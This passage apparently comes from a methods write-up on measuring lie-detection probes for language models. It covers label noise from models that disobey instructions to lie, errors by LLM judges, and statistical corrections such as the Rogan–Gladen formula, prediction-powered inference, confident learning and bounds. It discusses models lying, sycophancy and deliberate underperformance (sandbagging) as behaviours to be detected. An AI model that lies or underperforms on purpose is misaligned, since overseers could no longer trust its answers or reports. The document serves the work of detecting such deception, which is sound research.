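| check knowledge only and keep instruction labels | 500 / 900 | 0.752 | 0.876 |
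| drop failed lies | 300 / 882 | 0.920 | 0.883 |
| drop failed lies, then draw equal samples | 300 / 300 | 0.920 | 0.883 |
| use only questions both models pass | 282 / 282 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| drop failed lies, then weight easy and hard equally | 300 / 882 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Instruction labels make the probe falsely appear worse on the small model than on the large one, and dropping the failures makes it falsely appear better. Relabelling the small model's 200 failed lies as honest wouldn't help, because four fifths of its questions would still be easy.

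Using equal sample sizes doesn't help with the test score either, because 56% of a random 300 of the large model's questions would still be easy. Equal sizes are useful for training, where a probe trained on 882 examples would have an advantage over one trained on 300.

Comparing two models only on the questions that both pass is fair, but it leaves fewer questions, and most of them are easy. (The figure of 282 is based on the assumption that the two models' successes are unrelated among questions of the same difficulty.) More questions are lost as models are added. If ten models each passed 80% of the questions independently, only 11% would remain. Real models tend to succeed on the same questions, so the loss would usually be smaller, but one model that refuses most instructions to lie could still leave few or no questions.

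Weighting by difficulty uses every question that survives the filter, but it relies heavily on the rarest kind. The small model's score on hard questions comes from only 60 questions and has a standard error of about 0.037, compared with 0.014 for the large model. The researcher also needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models being compared, such as how many other models answer each question correctly. Even then, the 100 hard questions a small model can answer are probably easier than the 400 it can't, and weighting by two broad difficulty groups won't correct for that.

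The filter can also favour hard questions. In the example, the small model complied equally often on easy and hard questions, but Cacioli's small models tended to comply less on questions they found easy. Dropping the questions where they failed to comply would remove a larger share of the easy questions than of the hard ones, partly offsetting the effect of the knowledge check. Researchers should therefore report the mix of questions before and after each filter instead of assuming how it changed.

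Reporting results with and without the filter doesn't correct the bias, but it shows how much the results depend on the filter. In MASK, for example, larger models more often gave consistent answers to neutral prompts, so a small model could seem less dishonest merely because it had no belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, the tendency of larger models to be less honest became weaker. The tendency disappeared on a stricter measure, which counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten runs.

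Their figures for individual models show how large the effect can be. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave a clear lie or a clearly honest answer in only 31% of the scenarios, compared with 72% for Qwen2.5-72B. Between the two models, lies rose from 15% to 49% of all scenarios but only from 49% to 68% of the clear cases, so the increase looks much steeper on the first measure. The lower shares quoted earlier for larger Qwen 2.5 models come from another team's run of the scenarios.

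### Non-compliance in clinical trials

Medical researchers have long dealt with a similar problem, because patients in a trial don't always take the drug they are assigned. Suppose a trial offers a drug to 1,000 patients and withholds it from another 1,000. In each group, 60% would take the drug if offered it. These patients recover in 50% of cases without the drug and 70% with it. The other 40% are sicker, wouldn't take the drug, and recover in 30% of cases whether or not it is offered.

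| Analysis | Calculation | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| by assignment (intention to treat) | all patients offered the drug (54%) minus all others (42%) | 12 points |
| compliers only (per protocol) | the 600 who took it (70%) minus all patients without it (42%) | 28 points |
| effect among those who would comply | 12 points divided by 0.60 | 20 points |

Comparing patients by the group they were assigned to keeps the groups random but dilutes the drug's effect. Comparing only the patients who took the drug with the whole control group exaggerates the effect, because this excludes sicker patients from the drug group but not from the control group. Dividing the diluted effect by the difference in compliance between the groups gives the true benefit for patients willing to take the drug.

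Scoring a probe on instruction labels is like analysing the drug trial by assignment. The probe's measured lead over guessing shrinks to g times its true size, just as the drug's measured benefit shrinks to 0.60 times its true size. In medicine, the diluted result is useful because it estimates the benefit of offering the drug to similar patients, some of whom won't take it. A probe's diluted score has no such use, because a deployed model isn't under a researcher's instruction to lie.

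The exaggerated result corresponds to dropping failed lies but keeping every honest answer. This is easy to avoid with probes because a language model can answer the same question under both instructions without remembering the first attempt. The researcher can therefore find the questions it lies on and keep both answers to those questions. The same can't be done with patients, since nobody can observe which control patients would have taken the drug if offered it. If the model's output is random, a single attempt only estimates how often it would comply.

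Dividing by compliance depends on assumptions that can easily fail in probing experiments. One is that, in a drug trial, the offer of the drug affects recovery only through the drug itself. For a probe, this means that an instruction to lie changes the score only when the model lies. A probe that responds to the instruction itself violates this assumption, as a trial would if patients recovered merely because a doctor had offered them something. Another assumption is that no patient does the reverse of what the trial assigns. Qwen's 21 newly correct answers under an instruction to underperform are reversals of this kind.

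The division also does not make two models comparable. The corrected benefit applies only to patients who would comply, and another trial may have a different kind of complier. Likewise, the small model in the example complies on 300 mostly easy questions and the large one on 882 more varied ones. Even if both scores were correct, they would be based on different questions, so the researcher would also need a common set of questions or a common weighting.

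### When a judge does the relabelling

A language-model judge can relabel far more answers than people can, but its own errors may depend on the subject model. Hopkins and colleagues gave GPT-5 the full transcript and information about the correct answer, and it changed about a quarter of the original labels. For one type of sycophancy, in which a model judges a message differently when the prompt presents it as the model's own, it changed 46%.

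The new labels were probably better, but still far from perfect. Hopkins and colleagues compared five judges with one human annotator and chose GPT-5, which agreed with the annotator most often, on 53 of 65 examples (about 82%). Agreement ranged from 60% on games to 100% on sycophancy, but most categories had only ten examples, so the true rate on games could plausibly be as low as 30% or as high as 85%.

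These checks don't show whether judges make more errors on small models. Hopkins and colleagues grouped their comparison by type of lie rather than by subject model. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples drawn from about 30 models, or roughly five per model.

There is good reason to expect a judge's errors to vary with the subject model's capability. A capable model usually states its answer clearly and lies plausibly. A weak one may contradict itself, answer a different question or make an honest mistake, and a judge can easily take any of these for deception. The instructions given to GPT-5 left room for this confusion, because they said honest mistakes aren't lies but put any factually incorrect statement first in their list of lies. No study described here measures how a judge's errors vary with the subject model's coherence, so the size of the effect is unknown.

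Judge error wouldn't have to be large to matter. In the earlier example, across both instructions, the small model gives 300 lies and 700 honest answers to the questions whose answers it knows. Suppose the judge mislabels 15% of each, which is close to the rate of disagreement with human labels in these studies. It then marks 360 answers as lies, and 255 of them (71%) are lies. It marks the other 640 as honest, but 45 of them (7%) are lies. The difference between those two shares, 0.64, takes the place of g. If the judge mislabels only 3% of the large model's answers to the questions that model knows, the corresponding figure is 0.94.

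| Labels | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| true behaviour | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| instruction | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| judge | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The table assumes that the probe's true balanced accuracy is 0.90 on both models and that labelling errors are unrelated to the probe's score. Relabelling every answer removes hardly any of the false trend. The remaining trend would also be harder to notice, because the researcher could say that a judge had checked every label.

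If the judge sees an instruction to lie, it may base its label on that instruction instead of the answer, which defeats the purpose of relabelling. Cooney and colleagues reduced this risk by hiding the system prompt. But a judge that sees too little may be unable to tell a lie from a mistake, so hiding the prompt works best if the judge sees the model's neutral answer instead.

Researchers can also narrow the judge's task. Ren and colleagues had the judge extract only definite claims, which a program then compared. This gives the judge less opportunity to infer deception from a confused style, though it can still misread a garbled answer.

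Whatever the method, researchers need to check some labels by hand for every model, ideally without knowing which model wrote each answer. With 100 randomly chosen answers per model, an observed error rate of 15% has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, and a rate of 3% has a standard error of 1.7 points. That is precise enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the example. Researchers can also use this sample to correct the probe's score if they record the judge's error rates on lies and honest answers separately.

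## Estimating a clean score from noisy labels

A researcher who checks a few hundred answers per model can often correct a probe's score without relabelling the rest. This audit takes one random sample of the answers given under an instruction to lie and one of the other answers. The share of lies among the instructed answers estimates c1, and the share among the others estimates c0. Rearranging the formula for measured AUROC then gives:

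corrected AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (c1 − c0)

Suppose the probe's measured AUROC on the small model is 0.76, with a standard error of 0.02. The researcher checks 200 answers from each group and finds 120 lies among the instructed answers and 4 among the others. The estimates of c1 and c0 are then 0.60 and 0.02, so g is 0.58 and the corrected AUROC is 0.5 + 0.26/0.58 = 0.95.

### How precise the correction is

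Both the test set and the audit add uncertainty to the corrected score. The measured score has a standard error of 0.02, which becomes 0.02/0.58 = 0.034 after dividing by g. The audit's estimate of g has a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.02 × 0.98/200) = 0.036, which contributes another 0.45 × 0.036/0.58 = 0.028. If the two errors are independent, the corrected score has a standard error of √(0.034² + 0.028²) = 0.044.

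For a large model with a c1 of 0.98, a measured AUROC of 0.93 and the same standard error of 0.02, the corrected score is also 0.95. Its standard error is only 0.022. The correction removes the entire measured gap of 0.17 between the models, but the difference between the corrected scores has a standard error of about 0.05, so a true gap of up to 0.10 in either direction would fit the data. Checking five times as many of the small model's answers would only reduce its standard error from 0.044 to 0.037, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the test set.

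The correction becomes useless as g approaches zero. In the next table, the true AUROC is fixed at 0.95, c0 at 0.02 and the measured score's standard error at 0.02, and the audit always covers 200 answers per group.

| c1 | g | Measured AUROC | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
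| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

In Cacioli's second experiment, the instruction to underperform lowered Qwen's accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. With a g that small, the standard error would exceed 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An audit of 200 answers per group would estimate g as negative about 40% of the time. When it did, the correction would turn a score above 0.5 into one below 0.5.

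Epidemiologists have known this problem for decades. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978, recovers the true rate of a disease from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of sick people the test catches, and specificity is the share of healthy people it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to language-model judges. The formula fails when its denominator is small or when sensitivity or specificity is estimated from too few checks. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the formula to correct the results of a judge that decides whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. On a film dataset, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

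The same audit can correct the detection rate at a cut-off. Let a1 be the share of instructed answers that the probe flags and a0 the share of the others. Then:

share of lies flagged = ((1 − c0) × a1 − (1 − c1) × a0) / g

share of honest answers flagged = (c1 × a0 − c0 × a1) / g

If the probe flags 58% of the small model's instructed answers and 11.6% of the others, these formulas imply that it flags 90% of lies and 10% of honest answers. Repeating the calculation at every cut-off recovers the full trade-off between the two rates. Sun, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-based Nonparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Analysis*, developed a smoother version for medical tests and found smaller errors than with direct inversion. They also state that any such correction requires known values of c1 and c0, with g above zero, and non-differential label errors. If either condition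 fails, the data alone can't determine the true rates.

### Auditing each model separately

Pooling the audits of the small and large models saves work, but it gives both models the same g, 0.77. The corrected scores become 0.84 and 1.06. The gap between them grows from 0.17 to 0.22, because dividing both leads over guessing by the same number below 1 always widens the difference.

Pooling is also risky when a judge supplies the labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Youden's J to measure how accurately two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. J is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, and it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the other had 0.18 and 0.53. In one comparison, a correction that used the same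 error rates for both models gave a confident result with the wrong sign. This is direct evidence that a judge's error rate depends on the model it is judging, although two models are too few to show whether it varies with model size.

Errors in the audit push the corrected score up. If the person checking the small model's answers mislabels 5% of lies and 5% of honest answers, the estimate of g falls from 0.58 to 0.52, and the corrected AUROC rises from 0.95 to 1.00. The checker shouldn't see the instruction or the existing label, because either could influence the decision. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, have an expert review a random part of the audit and use those cases to correct the rest. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, provided the ordinary checks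 carried some useful information.

### Combining checked and unchecked answers

A researcher who has the probe's scores for the 400 audited answers can skip the inversion and compute the probe's AUROC directly against the 400 behaviour labels. If the scores follow the bell curves used earlier, this AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01, a quarter of the standard error after inversion. The direct method also works when label errors are related to the probe's score. Inversion is mainly useful when the scores for individual answers are unavailable, as with a published result. If the model is open-weight, anyone can rerun the prompts, measure c1 and c0, and correct the published AUROC.

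*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a method of the same name that combines a small checked sample with many unchecked labels. The researcher uses the checked sample to measure how far label errors shift an estimate, then adjusts for that shift.

For example, a researcher could use it to estimate c1. Suppose the small model gives 10,000 answers under an instruction to lie. A judge labels all of them and a person checks a random 200. The judge marks 57% of all the answers as lies but only 55% of the checked ones, and the person finds that 58% of the checked ones are lies. The sample apparently contains slightly too few lies, so the estimate moves up:

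estimated c1 = 0.58 + λ × (0.57 − 0.55)

The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. The judge's bias affects both numbers in the bracket equally and cancels out, so the method is unbiased for any fixed λ, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. If the judge mislabels 15% of lies and 15% of honest answers, the best weight is about 0.69, which gives an estimate of 59.4%.

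The gain in precision depends on the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the true labels, which *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses to plan sample sizes. In this example it is 0.48, so the 200 checks combined with the judge's labels give about the same precision as 385 checks alone, and the standard error of c1 falls from 0.035 to 0.025.

The same idea works for AUROC. The researcher calculates the AUROC on the checked answers with behaviour labels, then adds λ times the difference between the instruction-label AUROC on all answers and on the checked ones. With λ set to 1, poor labels can make this estimate less precise than the checked answers alone. This would happen for the small model, whose instruction-label AUROC has a standard error of about 0.024 on 400 answers. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing λ from the data, so that useless labels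 get a weight near zero.

In *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) extend the method to statistics that compare examples in pairs or larger groups, such as AUROC. They also work out that the best examples to check are those whose label errors would change the final statistic most, which aren't necessarily those with the most doubtful labels. The researcher must record each example's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. Wang and colleagues assign 30% of the checking budget at random, so that no example has a negligible chance of being checked.

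### Training a probe on noisy labels

Correcting a test score doesn't improve the probe. Several methods try to train a better probe from the same noisy labels, but they need error rates for each true behaviour, and the audit measured rates for each instruction. For the small model, these methods need the rates calculated earlier (3% of lies labelled "honest" and 29% of honest answers labelled "lie"), not the audit's 2% and 40%.

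Training normally adjusts a probe to reduce its *loss*, a penalty for predictions that disagree with the labels. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes a method from a 2013 paper by Natarajan and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*). The method changes the loss so that, on average, label errors cancel out. With the small model's error rates, the corrected losses are:

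- for an answer labelled "lie": 1.05 × loss if it is a lie − 0.05 × loss if it is honest
- for an answer labelled "honest": 1.43 × loss if it is honest − 0.43 × loss if it is a lie

An honest answer gets the label "lie" 29% of the time and "honest" 71% of the time. Averaging the two corrected losses in those proportions gives exactly the ordinary loss for an honest answer. The same holds for lies.

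Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extend this to any number of classes. Their method, *backward correction*, puts the error rates in a *transition matrix*, with one row for each true class and one column for each label, and multiplies the losses by its inverse. As in the formula for scores, the correction is unstable when the rows are similar. The inverse also gives some losses negative weights, which can cause trouble in probes with thousands of activations and few examples. A logistic probe that can separate the training data perfectly can keep reducing the corrected loss by making its predictions more extreme, so the researcher needs to limit the size of the probe's weights.

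Forward correction doesn't use the inverse. If the probe gives an answer a probability p of being a lie, the chance that the answer is labelled "lie" is 0.97p + 0.29(1 − p). Training compares this chance, rather than p, with the label. When p is 0.5, the chance is 0.63, which is the corrected cut-off calculated earlier for the small model. Forward correction did better than backward correction in Patrini and colleagues' experiments on images and text. But their proof requires a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, and a linear probe may not be.

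Neither correction is likely to improve AUROC much when its assumptions hold. If the error rates depend only on the true behaviour, the best ranking is the same with noisy labels as with clean ones, so the corrections mainly improve the probabilities and the cut-off.

### Finding the errors without an audit

Patrini and colleagues also estimate error rates without checking any labels. They assume that each class has at least one "perfect example", which certainly belongs to it. If a well-trained model gives a perfect example of a lie a 97% chance of having the label "lie", about 3% of lies must have the wrong label. In their experiments, this estimate was the weakest part of the procedure.

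*Confident learning* tries to identify the individual errors. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe an algorithm that works as follows for a probe:

1. Train probes by cross-validation, so that each answer gets its probabilities from a probe that wasn't trained on it.
2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among answers with its label.
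3. Count an answer labelled "lie" as probably honest if its probability of being honest reaches the "honest" threshold, and do the reverse for answers labelled "honest". If both probabilities reach their thresholds, choose the higher one.
4. Scale the counts to match the number of answers with each label, and use them to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong.
5. Remove the likely errors and retrain, giving more weight to classes that lost more examples.

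If answers labelled "honest" have an average honest probability of 0.80, the algorithm treats an answer labelled "lie" with an honest probability of 0.85 as a probable error, because it exceeds that average. Using each class's own average as its threshold adjusts for a probe that is generally overconfident about one class. Northcutt and colleagues report better results than seven competing methods on a standard image dataset.

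Both methods fail if the probe detects the instruction, because it then predicts every instruction label correctly, and the methods estimate an error rate of zero and remove nothing. Confident learning also assumes that errors depend only on the true class, which is false if a model disobeys mainly on easy questions. Researchers shouldn't use the probe under test to clean its own test labels, because removing answers where it disagrees with the label would raise its score whether or not the label was wrong.

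In a simulation in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a method that used no checked labels overestimated the share of positive cases by 0.21 when J was 0.20. Methods that used checked labels for only 10% of the data were approximately unbiased, even when the judge was wrong more often than right.

### Tests on language-model activations

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested loss correction or confident learning on probes that read language-model activations. The closest is *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025), which trained a small neural network on a model's final-layer activations, using the model's own uncertain judgements of whether statements were true as labels. It limited the effect of label errors with soft bootstrapping, which mixes each label with the network's current prediction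 during training. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) applied a transition matrix to a language model's predicted words, not to its activations.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained activation probes on noisy labels. The researchers flipped between 0 and 50% of training labels at random and tested on the original ones. They compared ordinary logistic regression with probes on features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into parts that are easier to interpret. These features gave no meaningful advantage at any noise level. The study didn't test a correction for label noise.

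It also found natural errors in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. A logistic regression probe trained on the original labels flagged many ungrammatical sentences labelled as grammatical, which suggests that confident learning could find some errors in activation data. But the probe agreed with the majority vote only about as often as the original labels did, so training hadn't averaged out the errors.

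### Matching the noise

Another approach is to give the large model's data the same rates of label error as the small model's. The researcher checks the large model's answers and builds two groups from them. To match the example, the group labelled "lie" should contain 60% lies and 40% honest answers, and the group labelled "honest" should contain 2% lies. The researcher then trains a probe on part of this data, tests it on the rest with the errors left in, and repeats this with different random selections. The training and test sets should be the same size as the small model's.

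If the large model's score falls from 0.93 to about 0.76, label noise is enough to explain the gap. This doesn't prove that noise caused it, since something else could have lowered the small model's score by the same amount. If a gap remains, it understates the true difference. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.85 on the small model and 0.97 on the large one. With matched test noise and equally good training, the measured scores are 0.70 and 0.77. Dividing the remaining gap of 0.07 by 0.58 recovers the true gap of 0.12.

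The direction of the errors matters. If a researcher started with equal numbers of correctly labelled lies and honest answers from the large model and changed 40% of the "lie" labels to "honest", g would be 0.71 instead of 0.58. This adds too little noise, so part of the false gap would remain.

Running the experiment with errors only in the training labels, and then only in the test labels, shows how much each set of errors contributes. The run with training errors probably underestimates the harm to the small model. In Wu and Wei's experiments, probes on larger models needed far fewer labels, so a large model's probe can better tolerate the same noise.

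### Why random errors are a poor imitation

Random corruption matches the number of the small model's label errors but not which questions they fall on. If those errors are mainly on hard questions, they may reduce the small model's measured score by less than random errors would. Random corruption would then lower the large model's test score too much and make label noise look like a better explanation than it is.

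*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested detectors of answers that a reference text doesn't support, using several kinds of label error. One detector, a language-model judge with a few examples in its prompt, agreed with 73.8% of the clean test labels. Randomly flipping 15% of the labels reduced this to 65.6%, close to the 66.7% predicted by the formula for symmetric noise. When the wrong labels came from human annotators who had disagreed with the majority, measured accuracy was 68.4% or 71.6%, depending on the selection method.

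Test labels from a language model raised the same detector's measured accuracy to 93.0%. The detector and the labels came from closely related judge prompts, so they probably share many errors. In an audit of safety benchmarks, *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) also distinguishes random label swaps, which can only shrink the gap it measured, from errors that depend on the score, which could enlarge it.

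Random errors may also harm training less than realistic ones do. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) fine-tuned a text classifier with 20% of its training labels wrong. Accuracy on clean test labels fell by 3.4 percentage points when the wrong labels were random and by 7.4 points when each was the option most easily confused with the right one. However, the confusable errors were also more uniform, because each option had a single fixed substitute, and each condition was run only once. The hallucination study found no significant difference between random and realistic training errors, so it isn't clear how general this effect is.

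A better control copies the small model's errors question by question. Wherever the small model answered honestly despite an instruction to lie, the researcher takes the large model's honest answer to the same question and labels it "lie". This keeps the errors linked to topic and difficulty, but a question that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one. A second version, with the errors placed on questions that are hard for the large model, is therefore worth running. If the random, copied and difficulty-matched errors all close the gap, the conclusion doesn't depend much on the pattern of errors.

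### When the probe reads the instruction

If the probe detects the instruction instead of the lie, disobedience doesn't lower its measured score, so correcting the score for disobedience introduces an error. Suppose a probe responds only to which of the two instructions the model was given, and distinguishes them with an AUROC of 0.75 in all three models from the earlier example.

| | 2 billion | 8 billion | 80 billion |
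|---|---|---|---|
| measured on instruction labels | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| after the audit correction | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| measured on behaviour labels | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The correction produces a false trend in which lies appear easiest to detect in the smallest model, though no single corrected value looks wrong. The error would be easier to notice with a probe that detected the instruction perfectly, because its corrected score on the smallest model would be 1.36, which is impossible.

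The noise-matching control also fails for such a probe. Honest answers in the large model's corrupted "lie" group come almost entirely from prompts that asked for honesty, while those in the small model's "lie" group come from prompts that asked for a lie. A perfect instruction detector would therefore score 1.0 on the small model's data but 0.78 on the large model's corrupted data. If the probe scores well below its small-model score on the large model's corrupted data, a likely reason is that it is reading the instruction.

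The audited answers can show whether the label errors are related to the probe's score. About 80 of the 200 instructed answers checked in the small model are honest. If the errors are unrelated to the score, a probe that flags 10% of honest answers in general should flag about 8 of these 80, and chance would rarely take the number above 13. If it flags 40, the errors are related to the score, and the researcher shouldn't use the correction.

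### Bounds for doubtful assumptions

A researcher who knows c1 and c0 but can't check how the probe scores the mislabelled answers should report a range for the clean score. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the narrowest possible range for a medical test's performance without assuming anything about how its errors relate to those of the reference test.

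In one of his examples, the reference test is right for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people, and a new test agrees with it 90% of the time. The usual correction implies that the new test is perfect. Without the assumption behind that correction, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 80 to 100%, or from 80 to 90% if it tends to repeat the reference test's mistakes. The bounds can be much narrower. An antigen test for COVID-19 appeared to miss 15.4% of infections, but the estimate rose to between 20 and 23.9% after allowing for infections that the reference test had missed.

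The same reasoning applies to a probe with a fixed cut-off. If the small model gives 1,000 answers under each instruction, and the probe flags 580 of those labelled "lie" and 116 of those labelled "honest", its measured balanced accuracy is 0.73. Its true balanced accuracy depends on how many it flags of the 400 honest answers labelled "lie" and the 20 lies labelled "honest".

| Assumption | True balanced accuracy |
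|---|---|
| none | 0.46 to 0.95 |
| the probe agrees with at least half of the wrong labels in each group | 0.46 to 0.70 |
| the probe agrees with at most half of the wrong labels in each group | 0.70 to 0.95 |
| label errors are unrelated to the probe's decisions | 0.90 |

For AUROC, a weaker assumption can be enough to give a useful range. Suppose that honest answers mislabelled "lie" tend to score at least as high as other honest answers but no higher than lies, and that lies mislabelled "honest" score like other lies. The true AUROC is then highest, at the corrected value, if the mislabelled honest answers score like other honest answers. It is lowest if they score like lies, because the probe then can't tell them from lies. For the small model, where 29% of honest answers are mislabelled, the range is roughly 0.69 to 0.95, so the true score could be below the measured 0.76. For the large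 model, where only 2% are mislabelled, the range is 0.93 to 0.95. The true gap between the models could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to 0.26, and adding more test answers would not narrow these ranges.

These ranges leave out sampling error and uncertainty about c1 and c0. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that looks for strokes in brain scans, shows one way to include them. It recalculated the software's accuracy over a grid of plausible error rates in the reference diagnosis, then again with 50,000 random draws. It discarded draws that implied negative numbers of patients and reported the share that remained. In the small-model example, about one draw in eight would give a corrected AUROC above 1 from sampling error alone. A much larger share above 1 would suggest that the estimate of g is too low or that the probe is responding to the instruction.
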